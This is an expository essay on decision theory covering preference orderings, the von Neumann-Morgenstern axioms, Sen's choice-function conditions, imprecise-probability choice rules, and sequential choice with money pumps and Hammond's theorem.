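# Preference Orderings and Sequences of Decisions

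## Preference relations, lotteries and decision trees

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and preferences bear on its choices. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything that deliberates and acts. Economists and philosophers commonly assume that an agent either prefers one of any two options or ranks them equally, and that these comparisons form a single ranking from worst to best. If the agent's preferences over risky options also meet certain conditions, a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s allows a theorist to describe the agent as maximising expected utility. Much of economics rests on that description, and so do some well-known arguments about how advanced AI systems will behave. It is less clear that the description suits an agent who makes a sequence of decisions.

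### One relation, four attitudes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who can have a holiday in Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff. X ≽ Y means "X is at least as preferred as Y", so the traveller finds X at least as desirable, or as worthy of choice, as Y. The theory takes this relation as basic and builds the rest from it. For any two destinations X and Y, whether X ≽ Y and whether Y ≽ X together determine the traveller's attitude to them.

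| X ≽ Y? | Y ≽ X? | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X, written X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y, written Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference, written X ~ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap |

Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse because in both cases the traveller strictly prefers neither option. An indifferent traveller judges the two equally good, whereas a traveller with a gap has made no such judgement. A small improvement to one option, such as a free breakfast, makes an indifferent traveller prefer it, but a traveller with a gap may still prefer neither.

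Completeness requires that for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. It rules out the last row of the table. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of expected utility theory, gives an example of someone who violates it: a person finds the qualities of an apple and an orange too different to compare, and neither prefers one nor regards them as equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the example of comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. Some gaps in preference can close in only one way once the agent learns more or thinks harder. Others could close in several ways, with nothing to determine which, and a few may never close.

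Transitivity is the condition that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Gustafsson gives a counterexample with three cups of coffee containing one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker likes sweet coffee and can taste a difference of two lumps but not of one. If taste is all that matters to her, she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she strictly prefers three to one. Her preferences are complete, since they cover every pair of cups. They are not transitive, because she weakly prefers one lump to two and two to three, but not one to three.

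Acyclicity is a weaker condition, which rules out only a series of strict preferences that leads back to where it began. The coffee drinker's preferences are acyclic because only one of her three comparisons is strict. Suppose she also wants to cut down on sugar, and so prefers the less sweet cup whenever she cannot taste the difference. She then prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a cycle.

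Another condition, strong acyclicity, will be important for agents with gaps. It rules out any cycle of "at least as preferred as" that contains even one strict preference. The drinker who cares only about taste violates it, since her two ties and one strict preference form such a cycle. An agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z satisfies it, even though her preferences are not transitive.

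A relation that is both complete and transitive is an ordering.

### Putting numbers on options and on risks

For a finite set of options, a preference relation is an ordering, meaning that it is complete and transitive, exactly when there is a function u such that X ≽ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y). If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, u can assign them 3, 2 and 1, or 1000, 5 and 0, because only the order of the numbers matters. If the relation is transitive but incomplete, a function can at best guarantee that u(X) > u(Y) whenever the agent strictly prefers X to Y. A higher number then no longer guarantees a preference, because any two numbers can be compared even when the agent does not rank the options they are assigned to.

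Numbers that represent only the order of preferences are useless for risky choices, because which gamble has the higher average can depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose one coin toss is between options numbered 2 and 4, and another is between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss ranks higher. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second toss ranks higher.

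Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, got around this by asking the agent about the risks themselves. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and an outcome is a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. We offer the traveller a ticket that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until the traveller is indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If this happens at three quarters, Bangkok sits at ¾ on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative distances between outcomes are the same on every scale.

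This procedure assumes that the traveller values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem replaces the assumption with conditions on the preference relation. It concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can build from them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. Write pX + (1−p)Y for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. The axioms, for any lotteries X, Y and Z, are:

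- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then for some p between 0 and 1 inclusive, pX + (1−p)Z ~ Y.

The relation satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y),

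where EU(X), the expected utility of X, is the sum over all outcomes of the outcome's probability in X times its utility. Any other function that does the same job has the form a·u + b, with a positive.

Independence means that mixing the same third option into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking. Textbooks state it in several strengths, and Gustafsson points out that a version that only forbids the ranking to reverse is too weak to prove the theorem. His example of a violation is someone who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, for fear of getting nothing, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because both of those options risk leaving them with nothing. The second choice is the first with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into each option. No utility function fits both preferences. If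 getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires $3 million to have less than twice the utility of $1 million, and the second requires it to have more than twice.

Continuity rules out infinite differences in value. A person violates it if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the extra candy bar. Many people think that attitude is reasonable. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a tiny chance of death for a modest gain every day.

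The theorem establishes only that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if a utility function of the required kind exists. It does not involve trades, time or losses. An agent who violates an axiom therefore has no such function, but showing that the agent will also lose money takes further premises. Gustafsson argues for the axioms using money pumps, which are series of offers in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. His premises include assumptions about how the agent predicts its own later choices, and a principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for nothing. An agent can also satisfy the axioms without calculating anything, since the function exists in the sense that an observer could construct it from the agent's preferences.

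### Rankings in the mind and dispositions to choose

So far "finds at least as desirable" has passed without comment, but there are two quite different things it could mean.

Many economists interpret preference as a pattern in behaviour. On this view, known as revealed preference theory, X ≽ Y means that the agent would choose X, or at least might, when Y is also on offer. Completeness then follows almost automatically, because someone who has to take either the apple or the orange will pick one, and the one they pick counts as at least as preferred.

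Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choices, not the choices themselves. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange may still grab the orange, so her choice does not show that she ranked them. Defenders of this view also point to preferences that no choice could express, such as a preference for one result of a lottery draw over another. They add that serious choices depend on beliefs. A student's choice of degree reflects what she expects it to lead to, so the choice alone does not reveal what she values.

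The mental reading need not require an agent to have already ranked every option. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to form a certain mental ranking if one were to compare the options. He likens this to a pocket calculator, which can produce any sum on request without storing a table of sums. So an agent who has never thought about two options does not necessarily have a gap between them. There is a gap only if the agent, on comparing them, would place neither at least as high as the other.

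The two readings differ sharply about machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists tend to class machines with plants and institutions, as things that have no states of mind but may behave as if a preference relation guided their choices. Functionalists, who identify a preference by its causal role in producing behaviour, can attribute preferences to a machine if the best theory of its behaviour requires them. Most of the formal results do not require settling this dispute, but it matters when asking whether a system has a gap, because a record of forced choices may contain no evidence of one.

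A preference relation predicts an agent's behaviour only when combined with a rule for turning comparisons into choices, such as never taking an option if the agent strictly prefers another one on offer. Given the rule, the relation represents the behaviour when the rule permits all and only the choices the agent is disposed to make. Permitting all of them is not enough, because a relation on which all options tie permits every choice and is therefore worthless as a description.

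Redescribing the options is a second way to make behaviour fit an ordering too easily. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclical, but perhaps staying at home feels cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. If so, "home" can be split into two outcomes, and the cycle disappears. The split is sensible enough here, but if an observer may split outcomes without limit, any behaviour will fit an ordering. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference. This makes the theory less purely formal than it first appears, since someone has to decide which differences an agent may reasonably care about.

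### Choices that lead to further choices

Everything above concerns a single choice. Decision theorists represent a sequence of choices with a decision tree. Its branching points are either choice points, where the agent selects a branch, or chance points, where events outside the agent's control determine the branch. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome.

The standard small example is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens. At the root of the tree, he can either have his crew tie him to the mast or sail unrestrained. The first branch leads directly to an outcome in which he reaches Ithaca, somewhat humiliated. The second leads to another choice point, within earshot of the singing, where one branch ends with Ulysses on the island for good and the other ends with him in Ithaca, his dignity intact.

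A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point the agent can reach while following it. Ulysses has three plans. He can be tied to the mast, sail free and then stay, or sail free and then go home. The first plan contains only one instruction because it leads to no further choices.

Reaching Ithaca humiliated is just like reaching Ithaca with dignity, except that it is certainly worse in one respect that Ulysses cares about. Gustafsson calls the first option a souring of the second, and would call it a sweetening if it were certainly better in one respect and otherwise the same. Sourings and sweetenings recur throughout the literature on sequential choice. In most examples the respect is money, so X⁻ is X minus a dollar and X⁺ is X plus a dollar.

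Before he sets out, Ulysses prefers the dignified return to the humiliated return, and either return to the island. He can't decide what to do from this ranking alone, because it ranks outcomes, and sailing unrestrained could lead to either the best outcome or the worst. Which one he gets depends on what he does when he hears the song, and he expects the song to change his mind.

The difficulty can arise even if his preferences stay fixed throughout, as they do in Gustafsson's examples. If he always has a preferential gap between the island and the dignified return, his preferences permit either at the later choice point, so at the root they do not determine what he should compare with the mast.

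Early decision theorists thought they could eliminate such problems by treating a whole tree as a single choice among plans, made at the outset. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory* reports that this view now has few adherents. An agent who has adopted a plan still has to carry it out, and at each later point some options are gone and the agent can compare the rest again. A preference relation compares options two at a time, as if both were available at once, while an agent acts at particular points in a sequence. The question is whether an ordering can represent what such an agent does, and what the agent could lose without one.

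## When choices from menus reveal an ordering

Suppose an observer knows nothing about an agent's preferences but can find out which options the agent would be willing to take from any menu. A menu is a finite, non-empty set of options, of which she must take exactly one. A choice function C assigns to each menu S the non-empty set C(S) of options in S that she would be willing to take. If the traveller would be willing to go to Bangkok or Cardiff but not to Amsterdam when all three are available, then C({Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff}) = {Bangkok, Cardiff}.

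The definition does not involve preference, so it leaves open whether the agent's choices come from an ordering, meaning that C(S) always contains exactly the options in S that are at least as preferred as all the others.

### Alpha and beta

The economist Amartya Sen isolated two conditions that bear on this:

- Alpha, or contraction: if the agent may choose x from a menu, she may also choose x from any smaller menu that still contains it.
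- Beta, or expansion: if she may choose either x or y from a menu, then from any larger menu she may choose both of them or neither.

Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* illustrates a violation of alpha with a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak on learning that the fish has run out. The switch is odd because the diner was not going to have the fish anyway. Someone violates beta if she would happily take either tea or coffee but, once hot chocolate is also available, would still take coffee but no longer take tea.

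Kenneth Arrow and Sen showed that a choice function defined on all finite menus comes from an ordering if and only if it satisfies both alpha and beta. It is easy to show that an ordering guarantees both properties. Alpha holds because an option that is at least as preferred as everything on a menu remains so when other options are removed. Beta holds because two options that are both best on a small menu must tie, and by transitivity anything that beats one of them also beats the other.

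For the other direction, let x ≽ y mean that the agent may choose x from {x, y}. This relation is complete because she has to take something from every pair. For transitivity, suppose that x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and consider the full menu {x, y, z}. If she may choose z from it, then by alpha she may choose z from {y, z}. She may also choose y from that pair, so by beta she may choose y from the full menu. If she may choose y from the full menu, the same reasoning about {x, y} shows that she may choose x. She may choose at least one of the three, so in every case she may choose x. By alpha she may then choose x from {x, z}, so x ≽ z.

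We still have to check that the relation reproduces her choices from larger menus. By alpha, anything she may choose from S is at least as preferred as each of the other options. Conversely, suppose x is at least as preferred as everything in S, and let z be something she may choose from S. She may choose either x or z from {x, z}, so by beta she may choose x from S.

The proof requires choices from the small menus, so Gray, in *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference*, describes the preference relation as the result of an exhaustive search of all choice situations. Suppose we have seen the agent choose only from pairs, and she took x over y, y over z, and z over x. No ordering fits these choices, yet she has violated neither condition, since no pair contains another. The problem would appear if she had to choose from {x, y, z}, because each option loses to another in a pair and alpha therefore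 rules out all three.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, point out that the early theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began, dealt only with the sets of goods that a consumer can afford at given prices. Marcel Richter found a condition, stronger than alpha and beta, that ensures choices reveal an ordering for any collection of menus. An option x is revealed at least as preferred as y if the agent may choose x from some menu containing y. Richter's condition is that if chains of such comparisons lead from x to every option on a menu that includes x, then the agent may choose x from that menu. The cyclical chooser above violates this condition through her choices from pairs alone.

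### Three options and a gap

Suppose an agent prefers A to its souring A⁻ and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. Suppose also that she may choose any option on the menu unless she strictly prefers another option on it. Decision theorists call this rule maximality, and it gives the following choices.

| Menu | She may choose |
|---|---|
| {A, A⁻} | A |
| {A, B} | A or B |
| {A⁻, B} | A⁻ or B |
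| {A, A⁻, B} | A or B |

Alpha holds because removing options cannot introduce a better one. She may choose A or B from the full menu, and she may choose each of them from both of the pairs it belongs to. Beta fails because she may choose either option from {A⁻, B}, but adding A rules out A⁻ and not B. No ordering can produce these choices. An observer who recorded A⁻ and B as a tie would expect her to choose only A from {A, B}, but she may choose either.

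The choices rule out an underlying ordering, but they do not show that the agent has a gap. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste makes the same choices when A⁻, B and A are the cups with one, two and three lumps of sugar, and she has no gaps. To tell the two agents apart, we would need other evidence, such as whether each judges the options she has no preference between to be equally good.

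Maximality is also more lenient than the rule that defines choice from an ordering, under which an option is permissible only if it is at least as preferred as everything else on the menu. The two rules permit the same options when the agent's preferences form an ordering. But if she has a gap between A and B, and those are her only options, the stricter rule permits neither.

A gap can come from uncertainty as well as from conflicting tastes. In one of Bradley's examples, the agent has no idea how a coin is biased. One bet pays £10 on heads and another pays £10 on tails. She prefers neither, so both are permissible. A third bet pays £11 on heads and £1 on tails. It pays more than the first however the coin lands, but she does not prefer it to the second. Adding it to the menu therefore makes the first bet impermissible and leaves the second permissible.

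Whether this is a fault depends on what "permissible" means. If a permissible option is one that is as good as any other on the menu, then all permissible options tie and beta is hard to deny. Bradley argues that "permissible" may mean only that the agent has no ground for rejecting the option. A vegetarian who crosses the meat dishes off a menu has not judged the remaining dishes to be equally good. On this reading, beta is appropriate only for agents who evaluate everything on a single scale, which an agent with a gap in their preferences does not do.

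That seems a good defence of violating beta, but the weak notion of permission has a drawback. Suppose one bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, while another pays a penny for certain and a further £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. If the agent considers every possible bias of the coin, she may choose the second bet under maximality, because it is better by a penny if the coin always lands heads or never does. Most of us would want some reason to rule out the second bet.

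The essay *Rational choice* goes further and treats neither alpha nor beta as a requirement of rationality. Its test is whether a sequence of choices could lead the agent to an outcome that she would not have chosen from all those available at the start. The essay allows her to choose either apples or bananas when those are the only fruit, but only apples or cherries when cherries are also available. The options B, A⁻ and A follow the same pattern as apples, bananas and cherries respectively. The money-pump argument against gaps relies on offering B, A⁻ and A in sequence, so this violation of beta does not by itself show that the agent will lose anything.

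### When pairs do not settle larger menus

Although maximality violates beta, an observer who knows which options the agent may choose from every pair can still work out which she may choose from any larger menu. This is because maximality satisfies both alpha and another of Sen's conditions, gamma, which says that if the agent may choose x from each of two menus, she may choose x from the two combined. If she may choose x when it is paired with each other option on a menu, then by gamma she may choose x from the full menu. Conversely, if she may choose x from the full menu, then by alpha she may choose it from each of those pairs.

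Other reasonable rules do not. Suppose the agent evaluates options with two utility functions and has not settled how much weight to give each. The options, with their two scores, are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.4, 0.4). No option beats c on both scores. If the first score has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, then a is worth w, b is worth 1 − w, and c is always worth 0.4. For c to be best, w would have to be at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, which is impossible.

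The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule, E-admissibility, that excludes c. It permits an option only if that option has the highest expected utility on the menu under at least one of the probability distributions the agent takes seriously. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, uses the same numbers as payoffs in two possible states of the world, where the probability of the first state can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. The paper compares maximality and E-admissibility with Γ-maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

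| Rule | From {a, b} | From {a, c} | From {b, c} | From {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | a or b | a or c | b or c | a, b or c |
| E-admissibility | a or b | a or c | b or c | a or b |
| Γ-maximin | a or b | c | c | c |

Maximality and E-admissibility permit the same choices from every pair but different choices from the full menu. E-admissibility violates gamma, because the agent may choose c over a and may choose c over b, but may not choose c when a and b are both available. We therefore cannot tell from her pairwise preferences alone which rule she follows.

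Γ-maximin assigns each option a single number, so it produces an ordering and satisfies alpha and beta. But it violates the independence axiom. The agent strictly prefers c to a, because c's lowest expected utility is 0.4 and a's is 0.25. If each is mixed half and half with b, the mixture with a is worth 0.5 in both states. The mixture with c is worth 0.2 in one state and 0.7 in the other, and its lowest expected utility is 0.325, so she now prefers the mixture with a. An agent can therefore choose from menus according to an ordering and still not maximise expected utility.

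Bradley counts the violation of gamma against E-admissibility. Suppose one bet wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, and another does the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias may decline either bet if it is the only one on offer. If both are on offer and she can take only one, E-admissibility rules out declining, because whatever the bias is, at least one bet has an expected gain of £2.50 or more. But she does not know which one, and it is not obvious why knowing that one is favourable should oblige her to take a bet.

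But she can toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. Her expected gain is then £2.50 whatever the bias of the other coin. Similarly, a toss between a and b is worth 0.5 in both states, so it beats c. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane cite a general theorem by David Pearce. If an option on a finite menu is not best under any probability distribution, then some random mixture of the options on that menu is better than it in every state.

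With the mixtures on the menu, maximality excludes c too. Schervish and colleagues cite a result by Peter Walley that the two rules agree whenever the menu includes all mixtures and the set of probabilities is convex and contains its boundary. They also construct a case in which part of the boundary is missing and the rules differ even when every mixture is available. Bradley objects that an option absent from a menu should not count against one that is on it. I think the objection is sound when the agent cannot randomise, but an agent who can toss a coin can add the mixture to the menu herself.

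Seidenfeld and colleagues then study, in their own right, the choice functions that E-admissibility suggests. They call a choice function coherent if there is a fixed set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function, such that the agent may choose exactly those options that are best according to at least one pair. Pairwise preferences can fail to identify this set. Suppose one agent considers only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 for the first state, while another also considers every probability in between. The difference between two options' expected utilities changes linearly with the probability, so an option that has the higher expected utility at both 0.25 and 0.75 also has it at every probability in between, and the two agents make the same choices from every pair. If c is raised to (0.5, 0.5) and all three options are offered, the first agent rejects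 c, because a or b is better at each of her two probabilities. The second may choose c, because all three options have an expected utility of 0.5 when the probability is 0.5.

They prove in general that, for a fixed utility function, every probability distribution has a finite test menu from which the agent may choose every option if and only if that distribution is in her set. Two different sets of distributions therefore lead to different choices from at least one menu, even if they lead to the same preferences between any two options.

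A medical example shows why this might matter. Two experts disagree about whether a patient is allergic, and the best treatment depends only on that. One puts the probability of an allergy at 0.4 and of sunshine at 0.2, while the other puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both regard the weather as irrelevant to the allergy. A third plan is to choose the treatment according to the weather, which carries a penalty of 0.01. Each expert values their preferred ordinary treatment at 0.6 and the weather plan at 0.55, so both reject the plan. But if we average their probabilities, sunshine becomes evidence of an allergy. Each ordinary treatment is then worth 0.5, so the weather plan, still worth 0.55, is best. A choice function based on just the two opinions excludes the plan and one that also includes the average allows it, but both yield the same pairwise preferences.

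Their axioms for coherent choice functions include alpha but not beta. In place of beta, they require that deleting rejected options never makes another rejected option permissible, and they add conditions on mixtures, continuity and dominance. They prove that every coherent choice function satisfies the axioms. Conversely, any choice function that satisfies the axioms can be represented by a set of probabilities and utilities, although the utilities may have to vary slightly from state to state.

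A two-place relation reappears in their theory, but it holds between sets of options. One set ranks below another if the agent would reject every option in the first when choosing from the two combined. So {c} ranks below {a, b}, even though it ranks below neither {a} nor {b}. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, also base choice on preferences over sets. They study social choice, where the usual consistency conditions lead to impossibility results such as Arrow's.

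### The guest and the last apple

Alpha, beta and gamma all compare choices from different menus, so they assume that an option stays the same when the menu changes. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, disputes this with the example of a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when one apple remains in the fruit basket, but would take an apple if there were two. If x is taking nothing, y is taking a particular apple and z is taking another, then C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}. This violates alpha, since y is permissible on the larger menu but not on the smaller one, yet nobody would call the guest irrational. Sen concludes that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

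An obvious reply is that the options are described too coarsely. A polite guest cares about the difference between taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another. Under the finer description, the two menus have only "taking nothing" in common, and the choices no longer violate alpha. This reply seems right about the guest, whatever limits there should be on redescribing options in general. But it weakens the Arrow-Sen result, which requires choices from every finite menu. No basket offers a guest both the last apple and an apple that leaves another behind, so we cannot learn how the guest ranks these two options by offering a choice between them.

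Bossert and Suzumura keep the options unchanged and add the norm to the theory. They represent a norm as a list of prohibitions, each naming a menu and an option the agent must not take from it. Here the only prohibition is on taking y from {x, y}. A preference relation then has to explain only the agent's choices among the remaining options. An ordering that ranks each apple above taking nothing fits the guest's behaviour, except for the choice of one apple over the other. If the guest would take either apple, the ordering fits all of the behaviour.

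They place almost no restriction on what the list may contain, and without a restriction the method could fit any set of choices. We could prohibit every option the agent does not choose and declare her indifferent among the rest. The explanation is informative only if we have some independent reason to believe that the guest follows that norm, so Sen's point still holds in this version of the theory.

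A menu can also change what an agent believes. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura explain the switch with a fixed ranking of outcomes. The person likes tea in a house without drugs best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and likes taking cocaine least. When the invitation is only for tea, the person doesn't know which kind of house it is and is willing to take the chance, but the offer of cocaine reveals that people take it there, so the person prefers to stay at home.

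Defenders of alpha and beta can respond that the conditions apply only where a change of menu brings no new information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* raises the doubt that those cases may be hard to identify without already relying on something like alpha or beta. If an observer's only reason for calling a menu informative is that the agent's choices would otherwise violate alpha, then no choice could count as a violation.

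## Choosing at each step of a decision tree

Alpha and beta compare an agent's choices from separate menus. In a decision tree, her menu shrinks as she moves along, because each choice and each chance event rules out some outcomes. Her preferences determine which of two lotteries she takes, but she can treat a branch as a lottery only once she knows what she will choose later on it. She also needs a rule for dealing with those later choices, and this rule can affect what she does as much as her preferences do.

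### Four rules

A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make. A naive agent considers all the plans available to her, picks one that leads to the lottery she likes best, and takes its first step without asking whether she will complete it. At the next choice point she considers the available plans again and may pick a different one. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. She predicts what she would choose at the last choice points, rules out the other options there, and works back to the present in the same way. A resolute agent starts by picking a plan as a naive agent does, but then follows it even where she would otherwise have chosen differently.

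A naive Ulysses sails unrestrained, intending to go home, then hears the song and stays on the island. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute Ulysses sails unrestrained and goes home. Lotito makes the same comparison in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, using an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A man would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, but once he has started he will prefer to carry on. The naive man becomes an addict, the sophisticated man never starts, and the resolute man stops in time. Lotito uses "myopic" and "naive" for the same rule. Gustafsson distinguishes them in *Money-Pump Arguments* because a myopic agent does not consider plans.

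In both stories the trouble comes from a change in preferences. It can also arise when preferences stay the same.

### A plan she will not carry out

The person in the earlier example prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. In a decision tree, she might first face a chance event with probability two thirds. If it occurs, she chooses between $1 million and an even chance of $3 million. Otherwise, she gets nothing.

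At the start she can plan to take the million, which gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, or to toss the coin, which gives her a ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ chance of $3 million. She prefers to toss the coin. But if the event occurs, she will be choosing between a sure million and an even chance of $3 million, and she will prefer the million. Her plan already allowed for everything she has learned by then. At the start both plans carried a risk of getting nothing, but after the event only the coin toss does.

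To separate the rules, we can add a choice before the event. She holds a ticket for the coin toss that is valid only if the event occurs, and she knows that someone will then offer to swap it for $1 million. She can pay $100 now to prevent that offer. Suppose she would still prefer the one-in-three chance of $3 million after paying the fee.

| Rule | Before the event | If the event occurs | Her prospect at the outset |
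|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Does not pay | Swaps the toss for $1M | ⅔ chance of $1M |
| Sophisticated | Pays $100 | Tosses the coin | ⅓ chance of $3M, less $100 in every case |
| Resolute | Does not pay | Tosses the coin | ⅓ chance of $3M |

The naive agent plans to refuse the swap, so she sees no reason to pay, but she accepts the swap when it is offered. The sophisticated agent predicts that she would accept it. For her, keeping the $100 amounts to choosing the two-in-three chance of $1 million, so she pays.

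Her prediction relies on separability, the principle that what is rational at a point in a tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. By the time of the swap, the risk that the event would not occur has passed. Under separability, that risk no longer counts, so she has the same choice as someone who was offered a million or a coin toss without having faced any earlier risk.

This is Gustafsson's money pump for the independence axiom, with specific numbers. The sophisticated agent pays $100 for a ticket she could have kept for free, and she ends up $100 poorer than the resolute agent however the event and the coin turn out. Paying was arguably the best she could do, since she could not count on herself to refuse the swap, and Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible given her preferences. He objects to the preferences because they make it sensible to pay.

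The naive agent avoids that loss but loses money in a different tree. Suppose her ticket pays $1 million if the event occurs. For $100 she can exchange it for the coin-toss ticket, and if the event occurs she can exchange it back for another $100. She pays the first fee, planning to toss the coin. If the event occurs, she pays the second fee and has spent $200 to end up with her original ticket. If it does not occur, she is $100 poorer than if she had kept that ticket. A sophisticated agent would foresee the second exchange and refuse the first.

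The argument against the sophisticated agent requires neither completeness nor transitivity, but it only rules out preferences that reverse when the agent mixes in a third lottery, and expected utility theory needs more than that. Suppose someone prefers X to Y but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with Z. Gustafsson takes a worse version of X, X⁻, that this person still prefers to Y. Mixing X⁻ with Z is worse than mixing X with Z, so by transitivity the mixture with Y is better than the mixture with X⁻. This reverses the person's ranking of X⁻ and Y, so the pump works. If the person instead has no preference between the mixtures with X and Y but is not indifferent either, this step fails, and Gustafsson has to appeal to his separate argument for completeness.

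The best-known preferences of this type come from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Each pair amounts to an 11% chance of a choice between $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. The pairs differ only in the other 89% of outcomes, where the first pair gives $1 million and the second gives nothing. As Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1968, an agent who chooses after the chance event, and considers only what lies ahead, will make the same choice in both pairs. If she prefers either option at that point, she will abandon one of the plans she preferred at the start.

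Gustafsson has a money pump for these preferences too. A fair coin toss between the two lotteries the agent likes less gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. A coin toss between the two she likes more gives the same chances. Suppose she holds the first toss and, once the coin has landed, can pay $100 to exchange whichever lottery she gets for the one she prefers to it. She will pay either way, so she loses $100 and her overall chances are unchanged. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 beforehand to stop the offers.

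### Hammond's theorem

These examples show that particular preferences lead to trouble in particular trees. A more general result, which Hammond published in 1988 in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, starts from behaviour in all trees and derives an ordering from it. Consider a rule that specifies, for every choice point in every tree, one or more moves that the agent may make. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, imposes three premises on the rule:

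- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree whose end points carry consequences from a given set.
- Consistency in subtrees: if we cut off the part of a tree that starts at some point and treat it as a separate tree, the permitted moves in it stay the same.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same set of lotteries available, the permitted moves lead to the same lotteries in both.

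We can find the lotteries a tree makes available by working backwards. An end point offers only its own consequence. A choice point offers every lottery available on any of its branches. A chance point offers every mixture of one available lottery from each branch, weighted by the branches' probabilities. The same procedure, restricted to permitted moves, gives the lotteries the agent may end up with. By consequentialism, these depend only on the set F of available lotteries, so we can call them C(F) and use whichever tree with this F makes a proof easiest.

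Let X ≽ Y mean that the agent may choose X when only X and Y are available. This relation is complete because the rule always permits at least one move.

The argument for transitivity starts with any set of lotteries F that contains X and Y. In the decision tree, the agent first chooses whether to take one of the other lotteries in F immediately or move on to a second choice between X and Y.

1. If X is in C(F), then X ≽ Y. She can reach X only through the second choice, so she may take X there. By consistency in subtrees, she may also take X when the choice between X and Y is all there is.
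2. If X is in C(F) and Y ≽ X, then Y is in C(F). Since she may end with X, she may move on to the second choice, and once there she may take Y.

The two facts have the same role here as alpha and beta had for menus, and the same argument works. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X is in C({X, Y, Z}) by the second fact, so X ≽ Z by the first. Likewise, C(F) contains exactly the lotteries in F that are at least as preferred as all the others.

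Deriving independence requires one more tree. In this tree, the agent gets to choose between X and Y with probability p, and otherwise she gets Z. By consistency in subtrees, she may choose X at that point if and only if X ≽ Y. The tree makes two lotteries available, pX + (1−p)Z and pY + (1−p)Z. By consequentialism, she may end up with the first if and only if she may choose it when offered the two lotteries directly. Therefore pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z if and only if X ≽ Y, which is the independence axiom.

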